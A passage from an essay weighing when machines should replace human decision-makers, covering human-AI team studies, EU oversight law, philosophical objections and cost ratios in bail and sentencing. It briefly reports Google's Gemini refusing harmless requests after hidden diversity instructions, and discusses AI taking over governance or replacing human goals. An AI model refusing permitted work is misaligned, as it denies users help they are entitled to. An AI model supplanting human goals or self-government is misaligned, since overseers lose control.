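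Complacency alone does not justify the higher bar. If the program in the example makes four mistakes when nobody checks it, an inattentive supervisor leaves the total at four, which is still better than five. Complacency does undermine a plan that counts on the supervisor to bring the four down to one. To justify waiting, Zerilli and colleagues need another reason. The program's rare mistakes might be worse than the expert's, tests might overstate its accuracy, or people's skills might fade until nobody could take over in an emergency. Each of these is plausible for some tools. But waiting also means one extra mistake for every 100 cases in this example.

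### Whether people do better with machines than machines do alone

People who keep the final say can also err by overruling good advice. The overall effect is best measured by comparing the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-machine combinations, the person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input.

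The combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. So advice usually helped people, but using the better decision-maker alone would have worked better on average.

The average conceals a large difference. When the person was better than the machine, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the machine was better, the combination did worse than the machine (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single set of experiments, which used the same interface and a machine that was equally accurate on both:

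| Task | Machine alone | Person alone | Person with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. With the birds, people seem to have known when to overrule it. With the reviews, the machine's advice made people much more accurate, but their overrides still left them four points less accurate than the machine alone. This is a problem for advisory use, because giving people the final say helps most where the principle would leave them in charge anyway and does the most harm where it would have the machine decide.

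The effect also depended on the task. Combining people and machines reduced performance when the task was to choose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). It appeared to help with creating something, such as text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but that average came from only 34 results and was not clearly different from zero. Bail, diagnosis and benefits decisions look more like choices among fixed options than creative tasks.

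Most of the machines in that analysis were not generative AI, the kind that produces text or images and powers chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later review by the same researchers that AI agents carry out and update, covers generative AI. The October 2026 version includes 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People and AI together again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the agents' errors probably remain, but the agreement with the earlier analysis makes the broad pattern more credible.

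Similar results come from face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier experiments and reports that people with AI help were not more accurate than the AI alone in any of them.

The typical experiment may still be unfair to people. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answers in some conditions. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session without finding out how they or the machine had done, so they probably did not learn when to trust it.

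Results were better in the studies that gave feedback, especially if the machine also explained its output. With both explanations and feedback, the human and machine together tended to beat the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.30), though the estimate was uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (*g* = −0.31). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them could account for the difference. Berger and colleagues also note that feedback helps less when it is late or unreliable. Someone classifying birds can check the answer immediately, but a parole board may wait years to find out whether a prisoner reoffends.

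### Laws that require human oversight

European law relies heavily on people to supervise machines. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the cases of contract and consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

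A company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces, because European regulators require meaningful human involvement. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, in which the courts treated an automated score as a solely automated decision even though a person was involved later in the process.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, credit and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. The article mainly requires that people be able to intervene, and does not generally require them to approve every decision. The Uber crash showed that people may fail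 to intervene even when they can.

As of December 2026, Article 22 applies but Article 14 does not yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Under the AI Act's amended *Article 113*, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. For systems built into products such as medical devices, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028.

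Article 22 may also change. In *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects to a proposal that would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi also reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states left this proposal out.

Green thinks rules of this kind are a mistake. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress the official's discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. He argues that all of them assume people can provide this oversight, though most of the evidence suggests they can't. Explanations, a popular remedy, can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. When officials do depart from the advice, as judges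 often do with risk scores, they usually make the decision worse.

Green also objects that oversight rules make bad tools look safe. An agency can advertise an algorithm as better than its staff, then answer critics by pointing out that the staff have the final say. When something goes wrong, the staff take the blame. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong, and both the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

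He finds the same confusion in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consider a computer's risk score when sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score that changes no sentences is useless, and if it does change some, the court needed to decide whether it was good enough to do so.

Green's evidence is stronger against relying on people to correct bad algorithms than against using algorithms to advise people. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people usually decided better with a machine's help than without it. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. An agency may have good reason to give its staff a tool if it wants them to decide better than they do unaided, but it has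 less reason to expect them to correct the errors of a tool that it would not trust on its own.

His alternative is to restrict which tools governments may use at all. Some uses would be banned outright, including police facial recognition and predictive policing, because he thinks greater accuracy would not cure what is wrong with them. For other tools, the agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision, and the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

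| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm | People by default |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People by default | Only people |

Where people decide by default, an agency could add the algorithm only if rigorous research showed that it improved their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green models this on the rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

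Green therefore accepts something like replacement in one corner of the table and rejects it elsewhere, however accurate the machine is. His proposal would probably stop some bad tools that current laws allow. It would also delay some good ones, and people would keep making avoidable mistakes while the agency ran trials and held hearings.

### Dividing the cases

Advisory use and replacement are not the only options. A machine can decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a person. In this invented example, the machine is confident about 700 of 1,000 cases:

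| | Machine right | Person right |
|---|---|---|
| **700 confident cases** | 686 (98%) | 630 (90%) |
| **300 other cases** | 210 (70%) | 240 (80%) |
| **All 1,000 cases** | 896 | 870 |

Applied to the overall figures, the accuracy threshold principle supports using the machine, which gets 896 cases right. If the machine decides the confident cases and the person decides the rest, together they get 686 + 240 = 926 right. This division applies the principle to each group separately, and nobody has to supervise a machine that is almost always correct.

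The benefit depends on how well the person handles the remaining cases, which are likely to be the difficult ones. If the person got only 65% of them right, the total would fall to 881, and it would be better to let the machine decide everything. One approach that takes this into account, "learning to defer", trains a program on past cases both to answer and to predict when a person is more likely to be right. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) places this work in a large literature on how to structure joint decisions.

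*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a proposal by the researcher Pranav Rajpurkar to let AI read the scans it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its output only when they were unsure. His team found that 227 radiologists did no better on average with AI help because they gave it too little weight.

Another way to divide the work is to let the machine approve cases but not reject them. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, a public insurer that handles about two million injury claims a year, planned such a system in 2018. The program first checks that the claim form is complete and that it can recognise the type of accident. A model based on 12 million past claims then estimates the probability that the claim should be accepted. If the probability is high enough, the program accepts the claim. If not, another model rates how complex the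 claim is, and the program accepts it if it is simple and otherwise passes it to staff.

The program cannot refuse a claim, so its mistakes can cost the insurer money, but no injured person is turned down unless a member of staff has looked at the claim. The insurer chooses the cut-off scores, so people still decide how much risk of wrongful payment to accept. The arrangement works because wrongly paying for a few stitches is a fairly minor error. A bail program that could only release defendants would be harder to justify, since a wrongful release can lead to a serious crime.

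Vaccaro and colleagues found some support for dividing work between people and machines, mostly by giving them different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the parts in advance, and their average result was positive but could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, but the studies also differed in other ways.

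The main danger is that the machine will make a mistake it is confident about, because it doesn't refer those cases to a person. Staff who see only the difficult cases may also lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. An organisation can reduce both problems by sending a random sample of the cases the machine was confident about to people who don't know what it decided. Where the right answer later becomes known, the organisation can also use the sample to check whether the machine is still more accurate than those people.

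## The view that accuracy is never enough for some decisions

Some critics of the accuracy threshold principle would object even to a machine that made no mistakes. They think it can matter who makes a decision, and how, as well as whether the decision is right. They therefore reject the fourth assumption behind the expected-value argument, that the way a decision is made has no value of its own.

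Dropping that assumption changes the formula. Suppose that having a person decide is worth *H* in each case, whatever the result. The computer should then decide only if

*p*<sub>C</sub> − *p*<sub>H</sub> > *H* / (*V* + *L*).

If *H*, the added value of having a human decide, is 2% of the difference in value between a right decision and a wrong one (*V* + *L*), the machine has to be more than two percentage points more accurate before it takes over. Until then, society accepts up to two extra errors in every 100 cases to keep the decision with a human. Higher stakes strengthen the case for a human only if *H* grows faster than *V* + *L*, which also grows with the stakes.

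Taken literally, "never enough" means that *H* is larger than *V* + *L*, since the machine's lead cannot exceed 1. A person who was always wrong would then be preferable to a machine that was always right, and hardly anyone believes this about medicine or sentencing. Some critics would reply that rights do not belong in a sum like this one. But most arguments for the view seem to justify only a limited number of extra errors, so it helps to estimate roughly how many, and to check whether the same arguments also count against human officials. If an argument applies to most judges as well as to the machine, it is a better reason to reform courts than to prefer human decision-makers.

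### Weizenbaum's outsider

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum came close to the absolute view in 1976. In a passage that Moor quotes, he called it "a monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge or psychiatrist knows that people cannot tell a computer. He allowed that computers could make judicial decisions, some of which might be correct, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought computers were outsiders to human affairs, much as people can be outsiders to another culture, so their grounds for deciding do not fit the setting.

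Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused lack of information with lack of competence. A visiting physician may be the best person to treat the sick in a community whose customs she barely knows, and a computer that never catches an infection may be very good at making decisions about infections. Moor also found the word "bases" ambiguous, since it could mean the machine's internal workings or the justifications it gives. He did not predict that a computer would one day justify its rulings with detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice, but he thought Weizenbaum had failed to show that this was impossible.

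Weizenbaum objected to computers making even correct decisions, so he would presumably have accepted many extra errors to keep them out of court. But people also decide on unacceptable bases, and if that disqualifies a decision-maker, it disqualifies some human judges. Tasioulas repeats two examples from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein: a judge influenced by their football team's weekend defeat, and the US asylum system, where one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although the system assigned cases at random.

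In his reply, Moor accepted that there may be good reasons to deny an outsider the power to decide, however competent the outsider is. Later critics have tried to give those reasons.

### Choices that lose their point

*Computers in control* (Kuflik, 1999) gives the examples of choosing a present for a friend and solving the daily crossword. Someone who has a program fill in the crossword gets a full grid but misses out on solving the puzzle. The philosopher James Lenman made a related argument in 2001. Tasioulas gives the weightier example of choosing a life partner, where people have a reason to decide for themselves even if a kindly parent or a government data analyst would choose better.

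Accuracy is never enough reason to hand a crossword over to a machine, even for a solver who gets half the answers wrong. But this argument has little to do with machines, because a human assistant with a good dictionary would spoil the crossword just as much. It also applies only to people who are choosing for themselves. It is a good reason to let patients choose between treatments, but it doesn't justify letting a judge decide a stranger's sentence.

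Kuflik accepts that people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, human or artificial, as long as they keep what he calls "background-oversight" responsibility. They must check periodically that the expert is still doing what they authorised it to do, and be prepared to withdraw the authority. This adds few errors, if any, and is equally sensible with a human expert.

### A decision-maker who feels its weight

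Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that people are owed a human decision even on matters that are not theirs to decide. Her argument has four steps:

1. Everyone is entitled to *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to people simply because they are human moral agents.
2. When a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of it. That person has to endorse the judgment as their own, aware of what it will mean for this particular life.
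3. A machine cannot do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
4. A machine that replaces a judge or doctor therefore deprives the defendant or patient of something they were owed, even if human experts would have reached the same conclusion.

A person who only reports the machine's output does not satisfy the second step. Someone might object to the third step because a future machine could be conscious. Susienka doubts that one could be, and adds that even a conscious machine would lack the relationships that give doctors duties to their patients and judges duties to defendants.

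She also objects that a statistical system judges people like the defendant rather than the defendant, and holds that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probabilities. Meehl's Russian roulette example answers the second claim well, since the prisoner has good reason to care which gun he gets. On the first, human judges also generalise from offenders they have seen before.

Perhaps the best reply to her main argument is that accuracy is part of respect. Suppose a doctor knows that a machine would probably get a diagnosis right, but agonises over it without the machine and gets it wrong. The patient could fairly say that a doctor who took their life seriously would have used the machine.

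Much of what officials do now also fails her standard. A benefits officer who gets through 40 claims a day is unlikely to feel the weight of each one. Susienka would probably agree, since she thinks there is something wrong with people who can make life-changing decisions about others and feel nothing.

She does not say how many errors a human decision is worth. She concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and she would not stop people from having an AI judge if they wanted one, perhaps because the courts have a history of bias against them. On this view, *H* varies from person to person. One cancer patient might give up a human decision for a one-point gain in accuracy, while another might require a much larger one.

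### Condemning the offender

If a machine decides criminal sentences, the public may also lose a way of condemning crimes. The philosopher Isaac Taylor imagines two judges. Judge Judy weighs every case herself, while Judge Joe always imposes the sentence that a program recommends. The program is exactly as good as Judy, but Taylor thinks Joe's courtroom lacks something valuable. Through sentencing, a community condemns what an offender did, with longer sentences for stronger condemnation, and this can show victims that the community takes their rights seriously. But somebody has to do the condemning, and although Joe chose to rely on the program, the individual sentences are not really his, because they do not reflect his own reasoning or values.

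Taylor's argument permits a program to replace a judge in sentencing, but only if the program is under "meaningful public control", which means that people with standing to act for the political community must keep moral responsibility for all sentences. Officials at a public agency who designed the program could meet this condition if they understood how it would sentence people, but a private company free to design the program as it chose could not.

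The philosopher Jesper Ryberg is not convinced that Joe fails to condemn anyone. Some countries set fixed fines for minor shoplifting, and a judge who imposes one does not reason about the amount. Other judges hand down long mandatory sentences that they personally oppose. In both cases, the judge still seems to condemn the offender. Ryberg also imagines a president who apologises to a mistreated minority and has an algorithm work out the compensation. The apology seems no less genuine. He further argues that the conviction and the punishment may already condemn the offender, so it is unclear why the sentencing process has to do it as well.

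Taylor assumes that the judge and the program are equally good, so his argument works best as a tie-breaker. If the length of a sentence expresses how bad the crime was, errors in its length also distort the condemnation. In the earlier example, where the just sentence is five years, judges who give three years condemn the crime too mildly and those who give seven too harshly. A more accurate program under public control might condemn offenders better than these judges do. The argument therefore seems to justify accepting very few extra errors to keep human judges.

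### Reasons and the rule of law

Tasioulas starts from the rule of law, which he defines narrowly as the requirements that laws be public, clear, stable and not retroactive, and that officials apply them as announced. He thinks these requirements mainly protect people's *rational autonomy*, their ability to step back from their inclinations, weigh reasons and act on their own judgment. People cannot plan their lives around the law if courts decide cases on some other basis.

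Tasioulas's main opponent is the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who would let a machine replace judges if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges did. For Volokh, "what matters is the result, not the process". Tasioulas thinks a machine that passed this test could still fail the people in court in three ways.

The first failure concerns explanation, since a losing party should hear the legal reasons that actually produced the decision. An image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies turned out to rely on whether there was snow in the picture. Similarly, Lex Machina predicts the outcomes of US patent cases from more than 100,000 earlier cases, using details such as the names of the judges and law firms. Its predictions are apparently better than patent lawyers', but a litigant who lost because of their law firm's name would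 have a legitimate complaint. A second program could write a persuasive legal opinion afterwards, but Tasioulas compares this to fool's gold. Modern language models are less vulnerable to this objection because they can read the statute and both sides' arguments, but it is still hard to establish that the reasons they write down actually produced the decision.

Tasioulas also thinks a judge should be answerable for the particular ruling. A machine's designers can answer for having built it, but this is more remote than a judge answering for a decision about the person in front of them. The last failure is a loss of reciprocity. In a trial, the judge and the parties reason about the same law, and the judge can show the parties that their arguments were considered. Juries extend this relationship to ordinary citizens.

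Human judges often fall short on all three counts, and their stated reasons may be rationalisations. Tasioulas replies that human judges could at least meet these ideals, so people can hope that they will. This reply is fairly weak if human judges make more wrong rulings than machines would.

He leaves open how much accuracy it is worth giving up for the three values, and expects the answer to differ between kinds of case. But he thinks reciprocity could lose all its value if a court's decisions regularly departed from the law, so courts must first reach a certain level of accuracy. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge, even though they know the judge might make more errors. Dhami would choose the algorithm. The offenders' preference deserves some weight because they would suffer many of the errors, but it does not show how many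 more errors they would accept.

### Reliable systems that nobody can explain

A similar dispute in medicine concerns opaque systems, often called black boxes. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a doctor can justifiably believe an algorithm's result if the algorithm is reliable, even if nobody can follow how it got there. Doctors likewise used aspirin for many years before anyone understood how it worked.

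In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this persuasive but raise several objections. A doctor who is justified in believing that a patient has cancer is not automatically justified in giving chemotherapy. An algorithm's recommendation of chemotherapy may depend on a hidden judgment about how much pain a longer life is worth, much as McDougall feared with Watson for Oncology.

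An algorithm's reliability can also change over time, whereas aspirin works the same way every year. Suppose a factory's pollution causes severe cancers in one postcode, and an algorithm learns to diagnose severe cancer in doubtful cases from that postcode. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep making the same diagnosis. Surgeons would then remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and the patients would appear to be cured. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial could expose the mistake.

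The factory example is about accuracy, so it calls for better and more frequent testing, with or without an explanation. The objection about hidden values grows stronger the further a machine goes beyond reporting facts that can be checked. If a biopsy can confirm what a program found on a scan, an explanation is hardly worth missing even one more cancer in 100. If the program chooses the treatment, patients need to know which goals guided the choice. They need to know the same about a human doctor, who may be unable to say exactly why a shadow on a scan looked suspicious, or may never mention that she values survival above comfort.

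### A right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, probably those about liberty, health and relationships. She wants public debate to settle which ones. In a 2021 poll, more than half of Europeans said they would support replacing some legislators with AI. Susienka treats the result as a sign of how far trust between people has fallen, not simply a mandate for more AI.

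In 2020, the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the case for a right to a human decision and found it weak. Human reasoning is often opaque too, so someone who insists on a human decision may not get a better explanation. He suggested that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would be more attractive.

If people could waive the right, as Susienka seems to allow, each person could decide how many extra errors to accept in exchange for a human decision. This would suit a patient, who bears most of the consequences, but it would work less well in a criminal court, where a dangerous defendant could pick whichever decision-maker was more likely to release him by mistake. The people he might then harm would have no say in the choice, so the state would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for human judgment.

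### Responsibility gaps

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine made the decision. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) use the example of a government deciding who qualifies for financial help. If an official wrongly refuses an applicant, that official is responsible. If a machine wrongly refuses an applicant, the government is responsible for installing the machine, but arguably not for each refusal it could not have foreseen.

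Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. They trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, as people do with a drunk driver who could not control the car but chose to drink. Mainz and colleagues take no side in this dispute, but they argue that the gaps, if they exist, have some advantage.

Their reason is that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. It can lead to punishment and guilt, but they think it is also bad in itself. Suppose Anna has been in a fight in which one person attacked and the other defended herself. Anna's parents would hope that she was not the attacker, even if nobody could ever find out. If officials and a machine would make the same errors equally often, using the machine spares the officials from wronging anyone. The philosopher John Danaher argued more narrowly that machines could relieve people of the burden of tragic choices,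 in which every option sacrifices something important.

Mainz and colleagues consider the objection that officials would also lose the chance to do good. They reply that avoiding a wrong can matter more than doing a corresponding right. A recruiter might assess two applicants correctly, or assess four and get three right but reject the fourth out of racial prejudice. If each right decision scored +10 and each wrong one −10, both records would total 20, yet the first seems clearly better. The example is persuasive largely because the wrong decision is prejudiced, though. An official who makes an honest mistake because of misleading paperwork may not have done anything wrong, so replacing her with a machine would do less to spare her from wrongdoing.

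Responsibility also matters to the people who suffer the errors. Suppose officials wrongly refuse five applicants in every 100 and a machine wrongly refuses four. Keeping the officials gives the victims someone to blame but means wrongly refusing one more applicant in every 100, which looks like a bad trade. Compensation does not always depend on blame, since New Zealand's accident insurer pays injured people regardless of who was at fault. Large organisations can also create gaps in responsibility without computers, because a refusal may pass through so many departments that nobody is fully responsible for it.

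Moor acknowledged in 1979 that "one cannot sue a computer" and that computers cause things to happen without being morally or legally responsible for them. He concluded that people have a continuing duty to ask how competent the computer is, what evidence shows this, and why using it is better than using a person. He worried that economic pressure would discourage them from asking. A government that automates decisions could make a named official responsible for answering these questions about the whole system, even if no official is responsible for each refusal.

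### Losing the habit of judgment

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry about what happens to people who stop making decisions. They draw on Aristotle, who thought that people acquire practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, by exercising it. A donor becomes generous by repeatedly working out how much to give, to which cause and when, given everything else the money has to cover. People get much of their practice in judgment at work, when they decide whom to hire or whether to approve a loan. If machines take over those decisions, people will get less practice and may become worse at judging. Eisikovits and Feldman think this would be true even if the machines were fairer than people.

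Some who hold this view illustrate the value of judging with a case heard by Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania. A man who had lost his job panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer sentenced him to 11 months, less than the two-year minimum, and let him out to work during the day. He completed the sentence and found a new job, but a higher court insisted on the minimum. Forer imposed it and then resigned.

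A statute took away Forer's discretion, so the argument counts against mandatory sentences and strict rulebooks as well as machines. Courts do not exist to improve judges' characters, so its defenders must also explain why the people affected should care. Kuflik warns that if people lose touch with the experience that informed a program's design, relying on the program will magnify their fallibility. Susienka's reason is that a judge who has to apply a harsh law to a particular person has an occasion to ask whether the law is right, as Forer did.

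These are reasons to leave some real cases with people, but not every case. Suppose people make errors in 5% of 10,000 cases and a machine would make errors in 4%. Leaving every case with people would lead to 100 more errors than giving them all to the machine, while leaving people 1,000 cases chosen at random would lead to 10 more. Tasioulas doubts that hypothetical cases develop judgment as well as real ones, so training exercises may not fully replace those 1,000. The number of cases people need to keep their skills probably differs between professions.

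### Moor's exception

Moor accepted only one of the general bans he considered. He argued that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them take priority. These include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth. People use these goals to judge every other decision, and by definition there is no more basic standard for judging the goals themselves. Since people want computers to work for human ends, they should not let a computer replace those ends with others, such as putting the welfare of computers above that of people.

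Moor's limit applies where there is no agreed standard by which a machine could be right, so *p*<sub>C</sub> has no value and the question of extra errors does not arise. Susienka and Tasioulas, by contrast, think a machine could be right and still be the wrong decision-maker. Moor also thought his ban would exclude very little, because people rarely change their basic goals.

Deborah Johnson objects in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that the ban is impossible to follow, because computer decisions already have values built into them. For example, Susienka points out that a bank may care more about avoiding bad loans than about judging applicants accurately, and may set its lending program to refuse many people who would have repaid. Moor could answer that the bank chose this priority and the program only applied it.

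That answer works less well when nobody chose the priority the machine applies. In February 2024, Google added hidden instructions to its Gemini image generator to make it show people of different races. When asked for German soldiers in 1943, it produced a racially diverse group. Google said the model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. Google's staff had chosen to promote diversity, but they hadn't decided how much weight the model would give it relative to historical accuracy.

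Johnson therefore seems right that people cannot settle every question of value before a machine starts work. Moor's rule is more workable if it requires that people be able to find out and change the priorities a machine is applying. Human officials raise the same problem, since a judge who applies a vague statute has to rank values that the legislature left unranked. Courts deal with this by publishing their reasons and hearing appeals, and legislatures can rewrite the statute.

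### The dispute of November 2026

The leaders of AI companies recently argued over a similar limit. On 25 November 2026, the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a debate about whether people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". It reported that some people at Anthropic think sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making from humans. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta had warned against a "handover" of society and Sam Altman of OpenAI against a loss of "agency and control".

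Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

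Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei opposes handing governance to AI, but thinks more AI autonomy is clearly desirable in many cases of driving, designing cancer drugs and writing software, and will save many lives. His view of such tasks is close to the accuracy threshold principle, although he said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to build more powerful AI on its own. On governance, he said society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" to efficiency or security. By that wording, humans should keep governing even if they make many more errors than AI would.

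Moor also reserved a role for people, but a smaller one. He thought computers might one day make the major decisions about running society better than people do, and that life could improve substantially as a result, provided people kept setting the basic goals. Amodei's stated position seems to rule out this arrangement even if the computers governed better.

The earlier example of the presidency supports Amodei's stricter view, because democracies already accept extra errors for the sake of self-government. The same reasoning counts against rule by unelected human experts, however able they are.

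Some decisions are hard to classify as either governing or carrying out a task. Predicting whether a defendant will return to court is a task, but jailing him based on that prediction is an exercise of state power. A legislature could authorise a machine to do both and retain the power to revoke that authority. That might satisfy a demand for democratic legitimacy, but Susienka would still object that nobody had borne the weight of sending this particular man to jail.

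## What counts as deciding well, and for whom

A court that jails people based on predictions can make two kinds of mistake that hurt different people. If it detains a harmless man, he loses his freedom and perhaps his job. If it releases a dangerous one, he may rob or injure someone else. The expected-value argument for the accuracy threshold principle assigned every mistake the same loss, *L*. When the losses differ, the decision-maker who makes fewer mistakes does not always decide better.

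In *Risk-Based Sentencing and Predictive Accuracy*, Ryberg (2020) argues that a court may have good reason to reject a risk assessment tool that is more accurate than its current one, and that a less accurate tool may be morally preferable. He later compared such tools with Covid tests, where a false positive keeps someone at home needlessly for a few days, but someone with a false negative may infect others, which is usually worse for society.

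Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have Covid. One test misses 30 of them and wrongly flags 10 healthy people, so it is 96% accurate. Another misses 5 but wrongly flags 60, so it is 93.5% accurate. In an epidemic, most health officials would probably choose the less accurate test, because they would rather wrongly flag 50 more healthy people than miss 25 more infected ones.

### The cost ratio

The same thing can happen in a bail court. In an invented example, 1,000 defendants are awaiting trial, and 200 of them would reoffend if released.

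| | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders detained | 140 | 100 |
| Reoffenders released (false negatives) | 60 | 100 |
| Harmless people detained (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Harmless people released | 700 | 760 |
| **Accuracy** | **84%** | **86%** |

The machine makes 20 fewer mistakes, so it wins on accuracy. To bring in the costs, let each wrongful detention cost 1 and each wrongful release cost *r*. The number *r* is the *cost ratio*, or how many times worse a false negative is than a false positive. The human's mistakes then cost 100 + 60*r* and the machine's cost 40 + 100*r*. The machine is better only if

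40 + 100*r* < 100 + 60*r*,

which means that *r* must be below 1.5. Someone who thinks a wrongful release is twice as bad as a wrongful detention should keep the human, despite the extra mistakes.

The figure of 1.5 is the ratio of 60 to 40. The human detains 100 more people, a net increase of 40 reoffenders and 60 harmless people, so the extra detentions are worthwhile only if preventing 40 wrongful releases matters more than avoiding 60 wrongful detentions.

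A cost ratio *r* also gives a rule for individual cases. If a defendant has a probability *p* of reoffending, detaining him has an expected cost of 1 − *p* and releasing him has an expected cost of *pr*. The court should therefore detain him when *p* is above 1/(1 + *r*). At a ratio of 1.5 the cut-off is 40%, and at a ratio of 4 it is 20%.

A computer that makes good predictions may still not follow this simple rule. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes tests in which language models were told how serious each error would be and had to choose between acting and holding back. Models without special training failed even with this information, either because they shifted their probability estimates or because they misapplied what they were told about the errors. In some cases the researchers also withheld information about how serious the errors would be,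 so a model first had to work out whether it could decide at all.

A machine that produces probabilities has one advantage over a person because its owners can change its error profile by moving the cut-off. In the example, they could lower it until the machine detained 240 people, as the human does. If 45 of the 100 additional detainees were reoffenders, the machine would detain 145 reoffenders and 95 harmless people. It would then make fewer errors of both kinds than the human, and nobody would need to agree on a cost ratio. If only 20 were reoffenders, it would make more errors of both kinds. A machine's performance at a single arbitrary cut-off is therefore not a good enough reason to accept or reject it.

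### Where cost ratios come from

Philadelphia's probation department worked with criminologists on a program to predict which probationers would commit a serious crime, such as murder or rape, within two years. *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (Ritter, 2013) reports that the department treated a false negative as 2.6 times as bad as a false positive. The researchers insisted that the agency's leaders choose this ratio, since they would have to live with the consequences, and said there was no single right answer. The finished program put people in the correct one of three risk categories 66% of the time. Geoffrey Barnes, one of its designers, thought its real achievement was how it balanced the errors.

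The ratio of 2.6 can't be applied directly to bail. A false positive in Philadelphia meant closer supervision by a probation officer, which is much less harmful than jail. The department also had a limited number of officers, and after reviewing caseloads and staffing, it decided to count about 15% of probationers as high risk. A limit like that can determine who gets flagged as much as any view about harm can.

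Ratios vary widely between fields. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates for criminal risk tools that run from 2.6 to more than 15. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) puts the cost of a missed case of syphilis at 10 to 100 times that of unnecessary treatment. For criminal trials the preference is reversed. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. These ratios imply very different cut-offs:

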